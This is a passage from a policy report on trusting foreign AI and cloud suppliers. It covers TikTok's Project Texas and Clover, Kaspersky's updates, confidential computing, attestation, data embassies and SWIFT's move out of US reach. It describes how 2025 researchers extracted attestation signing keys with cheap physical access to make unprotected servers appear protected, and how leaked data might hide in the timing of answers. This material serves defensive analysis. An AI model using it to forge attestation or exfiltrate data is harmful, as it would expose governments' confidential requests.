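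TikTok estimated that the subsidiary would cost $1.5 billion to set up and between $700 million and $1 billion a year to run. The subsidiary would also have to train its American recommendation algorithm without much of TikTok's global data. TikTok carried out much of the plan without waiting for an agreement, and Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reports that TikTok and Oracle spent billions of dollars on it.

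### Why the US government refused it

The negotiators produced a draft agreement dated 23 August 2022, which appears in the US Supreme Court (2024) case file. The government never signed it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, prohibited distributing or maintaining apps controlled by ByteDance. TikTok could stay if ByteDance sold enough of it to end Chinese control. TikTok sued and lost, first in a federal appeals court in December 2024 and then in the Supreme Court in January 2025.

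In its brief to the appeals court, the US Department of Justice (2024) argued that Oracle could not realistically review the code because there was far more of it than in Microsoft's Windows and ByteDance would keep changing it. TikTok replied that Oracle could speed up the work with standard industry methods and that the draft gave it 180 days for the first review. Officials had discussed the question at length with Oracle and still doubted that its review would be adequate.

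The department's better argument was that reading every line of code would not be enough. TikTok's "heating" feature lets staff promote videos they choose. An inspector can see from the code that the feature exists, but not whether somebody will use it to sell concert tickets or to help the Chinese government. Watching the app does not settle this either, since a video may spread because people like it, an editor thought it newsworthy or an official in Beijing asked for it.

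ByteDance would also have kept some access to American data and stayed in charge of writing the code. The US Department of Justice contrasted this with earlier security agreements, where officials could check compliance with simple rules, such as limits on who could enter a building. TikTok stressed that the draft let the government shut the app down, and called this remedy unprecedented. The government replied that it could use this power only for a short list of violations and would first have to detect one.

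TikTok called the government's fears speculative. The D.C. Circuit (2024) noted the government's admission that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. But the government said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content elsewhere at China's request, and the court found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied such manipulation. The government also cited press reports that ByteDance employees had misused American users' data even after the new subsidiary was set up.

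The judges accepted that Project Texas would have reduced the risk to some extent. They did not test whether Oracle could do the job, because American courts defer heavily to the government on national security. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that such inspections fail technically, but much better evidence that a government may reject them anyway if they still require it to trust the supplier's good faith.

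### Who controls TikTok's algorithm now?

President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law while his officials negotiated a sale. The deal closed in January 2026 and created TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45 per cent. According to TechInformed, ByteDance owns 19.9 per cent and affiliates of its existing investors own 30.1 per cent. The White House had promised in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that ByteDance would choose only one of seven directors and have no seat on the security committee.

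ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture. Under the terms in the venture's announcement, reproduced in *The TikTok deal is done finally*, the venture retrains, tests and updates the algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. It also reviews the source code with Oracle's help and has the final say on content moderation. The venture therefore controls the algorithm's day-to-day operation, but ByteDance designed it and may influence it through the licence, whose terms do not seem to be public.

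A recommendation algorithm is a trained model, so this case is a useful precedent for AI. Retraining from scratch would probably remove a preference that ByteDance had trained into the old model's weights, but not a bias in the program that decides what the model should learn to promote. Michael Sobolik, a China analyst, made a similar objection in PBS's *National security experts argue U.S. TikTok deal falls short*, saying that the training data mattered less than what the algorithm emphasised or censored. He expected Beijing to keep control of those choices. He is overstating Beijing's control if the venture can change the code as it likes, but the public terms are not detailed enough to show that it can.

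The licence may also conflict with the 2024 law. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that the law bars the new company from cooperating with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm (FDD, 2026). The Office of Senator Markey says the deal violates the spirit of the law, if not its letter, and has asked TikTok and Oracle how they guard against manipulation. The White House maintains that the deal removes the American app from China's control.

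The new arrangement keeps much of Project Texas, including Oracle's cloud and code review. Will Farrell, who was to help lead the original subsidiary, is now the venture's chief security officer, according to Silver Lake. The main change is in who owns the company, and it has made Oracle less independent because Oracle now owns part of the business it inspects.

Within days of the deal closing, users complained that the app was suppressing videos critical of the Trump administration. The venture blamed a power failure at a data centre. Outsiders could not easily tell which explanation was right, and the Justice Department had warned of a similar difficulty in detecting Chinese influence.

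### TikTok's European data

TikTok announced a European plan, Project Clover, in March 2023 and put its cost at €12 billion over ten years. Under the plan, TikTok stores European users' data in separate data centres and restricts what employees elsewhere can open. NCC Group, a British security company that TikTok hired that year, audits the controls, monitors data passing through the security gateways and reports incidents. NCC Group can observe data flows well, but TikTok is both its client and the company it is checking.

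In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), which leads the EU's privacy supervision of TikTok, fined the company €530 million. CyberInsider's *TikTok fined €530 million in Ireland over data transfers to China* attributes €485 million to unlawful transfers and €45 million to failing to inform users properly. The transfers occurred when staff in China opened European data remotely. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) calls this the first transfer decision about remote access rather than storage.

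TikTok broke the law because it had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's, according to the regulator's deputy commissioner, quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China*. The regulator gave TikTok six months to comply or face a suspension of its transfers to China. It did not have to prove that Chinese officials had taken anything. A rule like this is much easier to enforce than one that requires evidence of spying, because the company has to supply the proof.

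For most of the inquiry, TikTok insisted that it did not store European data on Chinese servers. *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban* (Duball) reports that TikTok admitted shortly before the decision that it had stored a limited amount there. TikTok said it had found the data through its Project Clover monitoring and had since deleted it. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July 2025. The discovery suggests that continuous monitoring can catch what years of written questions miss, but the regulator learned of the data only because TikTok chose to report it.

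*TikTok fined 530m by Irish data protection watchdog* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that TikTok said it would appeal. *TikTok Hit With Big Fine in Europe for Chinese Data Transfers* (Briefly) adds that the company objected that the decision mostly covered a period before Project Clover. TikTok says the Chinese authorities have never asked it for European users' data and that it has never given them any. NCC Group's monitoring could help test whether TikTok has given them data, but it would not reveal a request that ByteDance received in Beijing.

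### Kaspersky and the next update

Kaspersky had a harder case to make, because antivirus software can open almost any file on a computer and receives updates many times a day. In 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove the company's products, fearing that Russia could use them for spying. Kaspersky responded by opening a transparency centre in Zurich in 2018, followed by others around the world, and moving the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland. Visitors to the centres could read the source code and past updates, and rebuild the software to check that it matched the public version.

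In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and from updating existing copies after 29 September. The department concluded that Russia could direct the company and that only a ban would be enough. Kaspersky replied that the decision was based on the political climate and theoretical concerns rather than an evaluation of its products, and that it had offered to let a trusted third party check them. Both sides may have been right, since a product that passes an inspection can still give its maker a way into the computer later.

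That September, Kaspersky used its update system to remove its software from many American customers' computers and install UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. It had emailed customers that UltraAV would take over their protection, but many were surprised to find a program they had never chosen. Kaspersky's ordinary updates already had the access needed to do this, without a hidden back door.

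## Can encryption and protected hardware keep the operator out?

Confidential computing shuts the operator out of a running program and lets a remote customer check at any time which program is running. British inspectors, by contrast, spent years matching a few builds of Huawei's software to its source code. Confidential computing works well against a cloud company that might snoop, and it slows a model by only a few per cent. It is much weaker against a host state that can physically open the server, and it leaves the client state relying on American chip companies.

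### What customer-held keys protect

An older method is to encrypt stored data with a key that only the customer holds. The ministry keeps the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts data itself. The cloud company has to send a request to this device whenever it opens a file. A warrant served on the cloud company yields only scrambled files. The ministry can also make its files unreadable by disabling the key.

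Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American AI developers, offered versions of this in 2026. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it began keeping business customers' requests for 30 days, because some misuse shows only across many sessions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an offer to leave those records in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys and see only the type and severity of an alert.

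Both schemes apply to stored records, which the automated checks still have to read to find misuse. Keys give no protection while the model is answering, because it needs readable text. A ministry that holds its own keys has protected its stored questions, but an administrator acting for an intelligence service could still copy new ones as the model processes them.

### One request through a protected machine

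Suppose an official in the client state asks an American model to summarise a draft treaty. The server in the host state has a main processor from Intel or AMD and several NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic.

**Measured start-up.** Before the official types anything, the server sets up a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory even the machine's own operating system cannot read. As the sealed area starts, each piece of software calculates a fingerprint of the next piece before handing over control. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes this as a chain of trust in which nothing checks the first link, often code built permanently into the chip. The ministry therefore has to trust the company that designed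 the processor and the factory that made it.

**Attestation.** The processor signs the list of fingerprints. The GPU signs its own report with a key fused into the chip during manufacture and never exposed to software, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A checking service compares both reports with a list of approved values. NVIDIA runs such a service, and *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that some Google cloud customers can use one run by Intel, so that Google does not have to vouch for itself. The ministry now also has to trust NVIDIA and whoever runs the checking service.

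**The client's check.** The official's computer compares the fingerprints in the reports with those the ministry has approved. If the designers included the weights and the standing instructions in the measurement, the check would also reveal a swapped model. The reports also authenticate an encryption key created inside the sealed area, so the computer can confirm that its connection ends there and not at an administrator's screen. The ministry has to trust whoever wrote the software on the official's computer, since a supplier's app could skip the check. It also has to trust the reviewers who found no leak in the source code behind the approved fingerprints.

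How often the check happens also matters, because a single check is enough only if nobody can change the software afterwards. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, found it unclear whether verification happens on each request or only when the machine starts.

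**Release of the keys.** The model company has already run its own check. Its key server releases the key to the weights only to a machine that passes, and the machine decrypts them only inside the sealed area, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes. The host state's technicians therefore have a file they cannot run elsewhere. The ministry's computer now encrypts the draft treaty so that only the sealed area can open it. The model company has to trust whoever sets the rules on its key server, because that person could change a rule and release the weights to an unprotected machine.

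**Processing.** The processor decrypts the treaty and encrypts it again to send it to the GPU, which decrypts it in a protected part of its own memory. Both the treaty and the weights are readable only inside the chips' protected areas. The ministry has to trust that the chips have no exploitable flaw and that the serving software does not write the text anywhere else. The operator can still see when requests arrive and roughly how long they are. If the model searches the web for background, the search terms leave the protected areas, and the ministry has to trust the search company too.

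**Deletion.** The software returns the encrypted answer and erases the request. No chip can directly prove the erasure, so the ministry again relies on the code's reviewers. They have to check caches especially carefully, because services use them to keep parts of earlier requests to save time.

This procedure mainly removes the ministry's need to trust the cloud company's staff. An American order for the company to copy the ministry's requests would fail unless somebody also changed the software or broke the chips' protection. This is the kind of technical lock-out, described in the earlier discussion of "control", that makes it hard to argue that a provider controls the data.

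### Making the software public

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known attempt to let outsiders examine the software behind the fingerprints. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or other device to process itself. It ran only on Apple's servers from 2024 until June 2026, when Apple extended it to Google's data centres.

Apple records the fingerprint of each version of the software in a public log, and it cannot quietly remove entries. An iPhone will not send a request to a server unless the fingerprint of the server's software is in the log. If a government secretly ordered Apple to install a version that copied requests, Apple would have to publish that version where researchers could examine it. Such a log would have helped against the problem with Kaspersky's updates. However, researchers could still miss a carefully hidden flaw when they examine the software.

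Reproducible builds would add evidence, since anyone could then confirm that the binary matches the source code, which Huawei took years to make possible. Apple has published source code for only some components of Private Cloud Compute, so researchers have to study much of it as compiled code, which is slower. For the servers in Google's data centres, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that the two companies wrote the host software, which runs outside the sealed area, as open source.

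Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes other evidence. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the system and will give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. It has also published an Ernst & Young report, covering the year to April 2026, on how it prepares the servers (Apple, 2026). But Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so a foreign ministry could inspect the system but would have no say in what it ran. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections on Google's machines over the summer.

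Publishing code helps only if people review it. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) found that the software behind several smaller providers of confidential inference had received one professional audit, in 2025, and that volunteers do most of the checking. Two of these providers reported break-ins in November 2026. At one, the affected server was running in a development mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the attacker used flaws in the provider's software. A volunteer reviewer had noticed part of that problem in August but hadn't seen how serious it was. In a third case, four volunteer reviews, including one of Miller's own, missed a weakness in how a reseller handled encrypted answers.

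The chips worked as intended in these cases. For an attacker without physical access, a mistake in the software or its settings is probably easier to exploit than a flaw in the processor. A ministry would need its own staff to spot such mistakes.

### Which models can a ministry use this way?

A ministry cannot yet simply order the strongest American models in this form. OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI labels the feature as alpha, is still adding protected computing capacity and has given no date for a general release. Anthropic helped write a design for confidential inference in 2025, but the product it announced in September 2026 protects stored monitoring records, not the inference step.

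Google's technology is available in more forms. Apple's newest models draw on Google's Gemini family, but people can use them only through Apple's products. Google runs a similar consumer service, Private AI Compute. eWeek's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* mentions favourable audits by firms including NCC Group, which also monitors TikTok's European data, but notes that Google ultimately controls the infrastructure. In August 2025, Google began supplying Gemini on machines in customers' own data centres, with confidential computing on both the CPU and the GPU. This offer is the closest to a ministry's needs, but the customer has to house the machines, and Google decides which versions of Gemini to supply.

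Cohere has offered confidential inference on its own models at no extra charge since September 2026, and it plans to publish the software that serves them. Cohere is Canadian and has agreed to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, so its customers would have a provider based outside the United States, though the service still runs on American chips.

Open-weight models offer the widest choice for protected hardware. Tinfoil, a small provider, runs models such as Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on protected GPUs, and tells customers that it cannot offer closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. A ministry could also rent protected GPUs from a large cloud company and load an open-weight model itself. For now, most ministries must therefore choose between the most capable models with ordinary protection and somewhat weaker models that the operator cannot watch.

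### The price in speed

The hardware protection itself slows current GPUs only slightly. NVIDIA ran Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, on its B300 system with and without confidential computing. The protected machine produced between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent less text per second. The loss was larger for prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, than for prompts of about 8,000. Encryption adds a fixed delay to each piece of work sent to the GPU, so larger pieces are slowed proportionally less.

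NVIDIA sells these chips and had tuned the software for them, so a ministry's own results might be somewhat worse. The checks around the hardware also take time. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system for confidential inference and measures the time that its own checks and encrypted channel add to each request. The added time was a single-digit percentage of the GPU's computing time, though the test used a small model and the older H100 chip.

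The largest models have to run across many GPUs, and the links between those chips used to be unprotected. NVIDIA's B300 can protect up to eight GPUs working together, and VentureBeat reports that the newer Vera Rubin system encrypts the connections among all 72 GPUs in a rack. Speed is no longer a good reason for a supplier to refuse to use these protections.

Purely mathematical methods would let the ministry stop trusting the chip companies, but they are far slower. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the operator never holds readable text. The start-up Belfort released a demonstration on 30 November 2026. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, at two tokens per second, more than 20 times as fast as the best academic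 prototypes. At that speed, a 600-token answer, roughly a page, would take five minutes. Larger models need more computation, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 had hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. In the usual design, the operator also needs the weights in readable form, which a model company would be unlikely to accept in a foreign data centre.

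A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada needed up to 15 minutes to produce such a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion weights, while the run itself takes a fraction of a second. Later systems may be faster. The method would help a ministry detect an altered model, but it would not stop the operator from reading the ministry's requests, because the computer that makes the proof normally sees them.

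### What researchers broke in 2025

Confidential computing is meant to guarantee that outsiders cannot read or change the sealed memory and that a valid signature comes from a genuine protected machine. In the autumn of 2025, researchers broke both guarantees on Intel and AMD server processors. The attacks required physical access to the machine. A group from KU Leuven and two British universities bypassed the memory protection with a device that cost about $50. Groups from Georgia Tech and Purdue University spent less than $1,000 to extract the keys that processors use to sign their attestation reports.

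The stolen keys are the more serious problem. Reading one server's memory exposes only what that server handles, but someone with a valid signing key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and remote customers will send it their requests. The researchers showed that this also undermined NVIDIA's protection, although they had not broken the GPU. Customers rely on the processor's report to know that the GPU is connected to a sealed area.

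Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the products to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. Their reply is accurate, but companies selling confidential computing often promise that "no one" can see the data, and a buyer could easily miss the exception. The weakness comes from the encryption method these processors use to protect very large amounts of memory quickly. Companies can withdraw trust from keys they know to be stolen, but a software update cannot give a chip already in use stronger memory encryption. That requires new processors, and Ruiloba Portilla lists unpatchable hardware among the main drawbacks of relying on chips for verification.

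How much this matters depends on who the adversary is. An American court order to a cloud company's headquarters does not give anyone physical access to the servers, and a large cloud company guards its buildings well. But the host state can send its own technicians, or require the data centre's staff to let them in, and it has far more money than a university laboratory. If the client state fears the host state, confidential computing on these processors only delays the host state's access. The model company has the same concern about its weights.

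Operators can make forgery harder by tying attestation to particular machines. Apple does this with a ledger of its hardware, so a stolen key is of little use if it belongs to a server that is not on the list. Apple also says it does not rely on confidential computing alone against attacks from outside the sealed area. A ministry could keep its own list, with its engineers recording each chip's identity at installation and sealing the cabinets. These measures work only while somebody the ministry trusts is watching the cabinets, which is difficult to arrange in a foreign country.

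### American signatures

The home state has less need for physical access to the machine. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and the ministry relies on their signatures to trust the machine. The United States might try to compel two kinds of help from them.

One is a false certificate. Each company certifies which signing keys belong to its genuine chips, and an order could require it to certify a key that somebody else holds. This would have the same effect as stealing a key, but would not require physical access. The cloud company would also have to route the ministry's requests to the impostor machine, but in the three-state case that company is often American too and could receive its own order.

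The other is an altered update. Processors and GPUs get occasional updates to their built-in code, and they accept only versions signed by their designer. A version that weakened the sealed area would carry a genuine signature. Its new fingerprint would appear in the attestation report, so the ministry would know that the code had changed. The ministry could refuse to send requests until somebody had examined the update, but outsiders cannot inspect much of this code, and a refusal might mean going without a real security fix.

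No such order to a chip company is publicly known. The closest precedent is the FBI's unresolved 2016 dispute with Apple, which was largely about Apple's signature, because iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed. It is also unclear whether a chip designer counts as a provider under American surveillance law, even under the broader 2024 definition, because a company may have no access to a chip it sold years ago.

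The companies would have strong reasons to fight such an order, because one proven case would drive away foreign customers. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and NVIDIA publicly denied that its chips had any. An intelligence service would also have simpler options, such as breaking into the official's laptop, which holds both the treaty and the summary in plain text. The risk of a compelled signature is probably small for most ministries, but a ministry cannot measure it. Attestation cannot reveal a compelled signature, because the companies under order would supply the evidence.

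### More than one signer

One answer is to require several signatures, so that no single company can vouch for a false machine. On Google's servers, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, for any component that could leak users' data. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that an attacker who had compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA and Google would fail.

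That protects well against a thief or a corrupt employee, but much less against the United States, which could give orders to all three companies. *OpenPcc* has the same limit, since its separately verifiable roots of trust are an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. A ministry worried about a government needs signers in different countries as well as different companies.

A second signer could be a small security chip like Google's Titan, which takes part in Apple's arrangement and checks how a server starts up. A client state could ask a maker it trusts for a comparable chip, and its computers would then require both signatures. The chip could be based on OpenTitan, a published design managed by the British non-profit lowRISC. The state would still have to make sure that the factory had followed the design.

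But a second signature only makes a false report harder to produce. It doesn't stop a processor or GPU from leaking the text it is working on, because the small chip can record what the server loaded at start-up but cannot monitor what happens inside the GPU. Replacing the main chips would be the thorough solution. The British company Arm has designed its own form of confidential computing, which chip makers in other countries can license, and Chinese companies make server processors with similar features. But few GPUs other than American designs can run a frontier model at a reasonable cost. Mixing chips from rival countries could also increase the risk of a leak, because each additional chip that handles readable text could leak it.

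Controlling what leaves the building is more practical. A leaking chip still has to get its data out, just as an altered version of Azure would have had to get data past T-Systems. Ruiloba Portilla describes network taps, which are devices vetted by both sides that examine traffic between servers. The most thorough versions would need changes to proprietary hardware close to the chips and would have to handle an enormous volume of data. Monitoring the line out of the building is easier. If the deployment should send only encrypted answers to known ministry addresses, a gateway built by the client state can block everything else. An attacker might still hide a little information in the timing or size of the answers, but extracting a long document that way would be slow.

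### Confidential computing as an export

Some Americans see confidential computing as a way to sell AI to governments that distrust the United States. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made this case in December 2025 in its advice on the Trump administration's programme for promoting AI exports. For foreign governments worried about sovereignty, IFP recommends offering data centres inside the country together with confidential computing. The customer would get a technical guarantee of privacy, and American companies would keep control of how much computing power each customer receives. Ruiloba Portilla also expects verifiable privacy to attract foreign customers.

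The proposal relies on a feature that most advanced AI chips already have and that costs little to switch on. It would let a ministry check a supplier's promise not to read the ministry's requests, which is more than data residency or an American company's local subsidiary provides. IFP also suggests giving buyers tools to test closed models without seeing the weights. A buyer could then use attestation to confirm that its ministries were using the model it had tested, which would help protect against alteration.

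The same document shows why a cautious government might hesitate. It favors cloud services run by American companies partly because they are "sticky", tying commercial success to long-term dependence on American infrastructure, and partly because the operator can "revoke access if necessary". Its reasons also include the risk that chips will reach China. It acknowledges that buyers may keep American products out of critical work if they fear that the United States will use those products as a weapon. Confidential computing does not remove that fear, because it does not stop the operator from cutting off access.

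The American government could make the offer more convincing without giving up its export controls. It could let buyers run their own checking service, keep their own register of chips and add a second signer from another country. It could also promise not to compel false signatures, though a foreign ministry could not check that promise. For a health or tax ministry that mainly worries about the cloud company's staff or an ordinary warrant, the package IFP describes would already be a clear improvement. A foreign ministry negotiating with Washington would be wiser to keep its most sensitive drafts on its own machines.

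## Can a treaty give a data centre immunity?

The protected hardware in current servers cannot reliably keep out a host state that sends technicians to open the machines, but a treaty can forbid those technicians to enter the room. Estonia has had such a treaty with Luxembourg since 2017, covering copies of Estonia's most important government databases. A data centre in one state that is legally protected as the property of another is called a data embassy.

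A treaty of this kind can restrain the host state, but it places no duty on the home state of the companies that supply the technology. It also cannot physically protect the machines from a drone attack.

### Estonia's room in Luxembourg

Estonia runs much of its government online. After cyberattacks took down banks, newspapers and government websites in 2007, officials decided to keep copies of key systems abroad. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) reports that the land, population and business registers and the state gazette are in a data centre in Betzdorf, Luxembourg. The director of Luxembourg's government IT centre told Euronews (2019) that his government had provided the data-centre services "along with immunity", and that the immunity was the innovative part.

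The *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* (2017) protects the room, the equipment and the data separately. Luxembourg may not search or seize the room, and its officials, soldiers and police may enter only with the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. In a fire or similar emergency, Luxembourg may presume that approval. The servers and software licences belong to Estonia and are immune from every form of legal process, so a creditor with a judgment against Estonia could not take them. The data counts as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg also may not search or seize.

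Much of this comes from the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects an embassy's premises, archives and communications. A server room has no ambassador and conducts no diplomacy, so the convention probably doesn't cover it. The two governments wrote in the preamble that their agreement was "in the spirit of" the convention but that the convention was "not sufficient" for hosting data, so they granted the protections directly. The room's communications get the same treatment as an embassy's, and Estonia may use any encryption it likes and send storage devices by diplomatic courier. The fire exception is closer to the 1963 convention on consulates, since the 1961 convention has no such exception for embassies. Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), which reproduces a law scholar's abstract, calls the result a *sui generis* (one of its own kind)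 regime.

If the two states cannot settle a dispute by negotiation, three arbitrators decide it. Each state appoints one, and those two choose a president who is a national of neither state. If either state stalls, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointments. The arbitrators' decision is final and binding. Either state can leave the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice, almost twice the notice Microsoft gave its German customers.

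The agreement also covers a case Estonia has good reason to fear, in which nobody can identify its authorised representative when the agreement ends. Luxembourg must then guard the data as it guards its own archives and hand it only to "a legal representative" of Estonia. After an invasion, both a government in exile and one installed by the occupier might claim to be that representative, and the agreement has no rule for choosing between them.

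The treaty has no clause about outside inspection. Estonia has less need of one than the customers of Microsoft's German trustee did, because it owns the machines, can visit them and can encrypt what they store. It would have a fair chance of noticing an intrusion.

### Monaco, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Monaco covers about two square kilometres, so it can't keep a distant backup on its own territory.

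Bahrain used a domestic law instead of a treaty. Legislative Decree 56 of 2018 lets foreign states apply their own laws to designated cloud environments in Bahrain, subject to case-by-case approval. A government can set up this kind of arrangement faster than it can negotiate a treaty, but the arrangement is easier to undo. Bahrain could amend its decree without another state's consent, whereas Luxembourg would have to give notice and could face arbitration.

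Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until 14 May of that year. It has three types of hub:

| Hub | Who uses it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign state, in a dedicated environment | That state's law only |
| Extended | An operator and its own users | The law of the foreign state concerned |
| Virtual | Customers of a service provider, in a shared environment | The law of the foreign state the customer designates |

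A virtual hub could in principle let a European company run a model in Riyadh under European law. This goes much further than Estonia's single room, because the host would give up part of its authority over commercial traffic from many countries. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* reports that the Saudi law was still a draft in August 2026. It also notes that Saudi Arabia and Bahrain are offering to act as hosts, not trying to protect their own data abroad.

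### A framework for AI

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, proposes extending the idea from stored records to AI. It sets out five areas in which the two states must build trust: political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. The framework is voluntary and is meant as a starting point for negotiating bilateral agreements.

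Some of its advice would fill gaps in the Estonian agreement. It recommends confidential computing for sensitive work, and encryption whose keys no intermediary holds. The operator should log every request for access or disclosure, from the host state or anyone else. An independent body, such as a joint commission, should regularly review the audit results. The parties should also commission safety evaluations of the AI and practise moving the work elsewhere.

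The framework also recommends temporary guarantees that a surge in the host's own demand will not displace the foreign user. Estonia hardly needs this, because it keeps backups in Luxembourg and runs the originals at home. A state that goes abroad because it lacks the electricity or chips for AI might have no working copy at home. After a dispute, it could take back its data and perhaps the weights, but it would still have to find thousands of processors to run them on, so the notice period may matter more to it than the inviolability of the building.

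The legal protections cover less than the technical ones. A log and a joint commission would help the client state see what the host had asked for, but they would not reveal a secret order that the supplier's home government had served on the company's headquarters.

### The supplier's government

A treaty binds only the states that sign it. If an American company ran a data embassy in Luxembourg and controlled the data, a US court could still order the company to produce it under the CLOUD Act, despite Luxembourg's promise not to enter the premises. An agreement with the Netherlands makes the International Criminal Court's premises inviolable, but the court's chief prosecutor reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after US sanctions in 2025.

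An article in Internet Policy Review argues that even Estonia's project was never fully sovereign, because Microsoft helped to test the idea and companies such as Dell EMC and Ericsson supported the country's government cloud. This criticism does not distinguish between relying on a company for equipment and relying on one that controls the data. A manufacturer that has sold Estonia a server does not control the files on it, so a warrant served on the manufacturer would not produce them, though Estonia would still need the manufacturer for updates and spare parts. The criticism is stronger for the Saudi plans, which depend on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle, especially if an American cloud company also operates the service.

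The client state could also ask the home state to sign. A promise by the United States not to use its legal powers against a particular data centre would formally close the gap, but Washington does not seem inclined to make one. EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026) describes a memo of 23 November in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act.

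### Swift moves its European traffic

The European-built barrier to American access with the longest record is in banking. Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between banks. It used to keep copies of European messages at its centre in the United States as well as in Europe. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began demanding records from the American centre through administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without first going to a judge.

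Newspapers revealed the secret programme in June 2006. European data-protection authorities found several breaches of their rules, according to the compliance company MineOS. DatacenterDynamics reports that members of the European Parliament then called on Swift either to stop copying European data to the United States or to move its second site out of American jurisdiction. But the Belgian regulator concluded in December 2008 that Swift had complied with Belgian law.

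By then Swift had decided to reorganise its network. Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* announced a new centre in Switzerland, at a one-off cost of €150 million. The reasons it gave were data protection, extra capacity, resilience and lower unit costs. The Swiss centre would back up the Dutch one, so that messages between European banks could stay in Europe. Swift planned to open it by the end of 2009, and according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, the routing changed at the beginning of 2010. Messages between a European bank and an American one still go to all three centres, as Swift's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

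The move cut off much of the data the Treasury had been collecting. Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French anti-terrorist judge who had reviewed the American programme for the European Commission, had warned in March 2009 that it might "seriously compromise" the programme's effectiveness (Agence Europe, *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem*, 2009). EU governments were sympathetic, and the Council of the European Union (2009) approved signing an interim agreement that would restore American access from 1 February 2010.

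The European Parliament voted the interim agreement down on 11 February. The two sides signed a revised version on 28 June. Parliament approved it on 8 July, and Obama welcomed the vote the same day in *Statement on the European Union-United States Agreement* (2010). The agreement took effect on 1 August, by which time the European traffic had been out of the Treasury's regular reach for about seven months.

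### The terms on which access returned

The *Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2010), as printed in the EU's Official Journal, gave the Americans different terms from their old arrangement. The US Treasury must send a copy of each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that the request specifies the data as clearly as possible, justifies the need for it and is as narrow as possible. Once Europol confirms this, the request is legally binding inside the EU, and Swift must send the data.

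Requests may not cover transfers within the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary euro payments. American analysts may search the data only if they already have evidence linking the subject to terrorism or its financing, and they may not use data mining. Within five years, they must delete any data they have not extracted. The European Commission (2017) describes regular joint reviews that include representatives of two European data-protection authorities.

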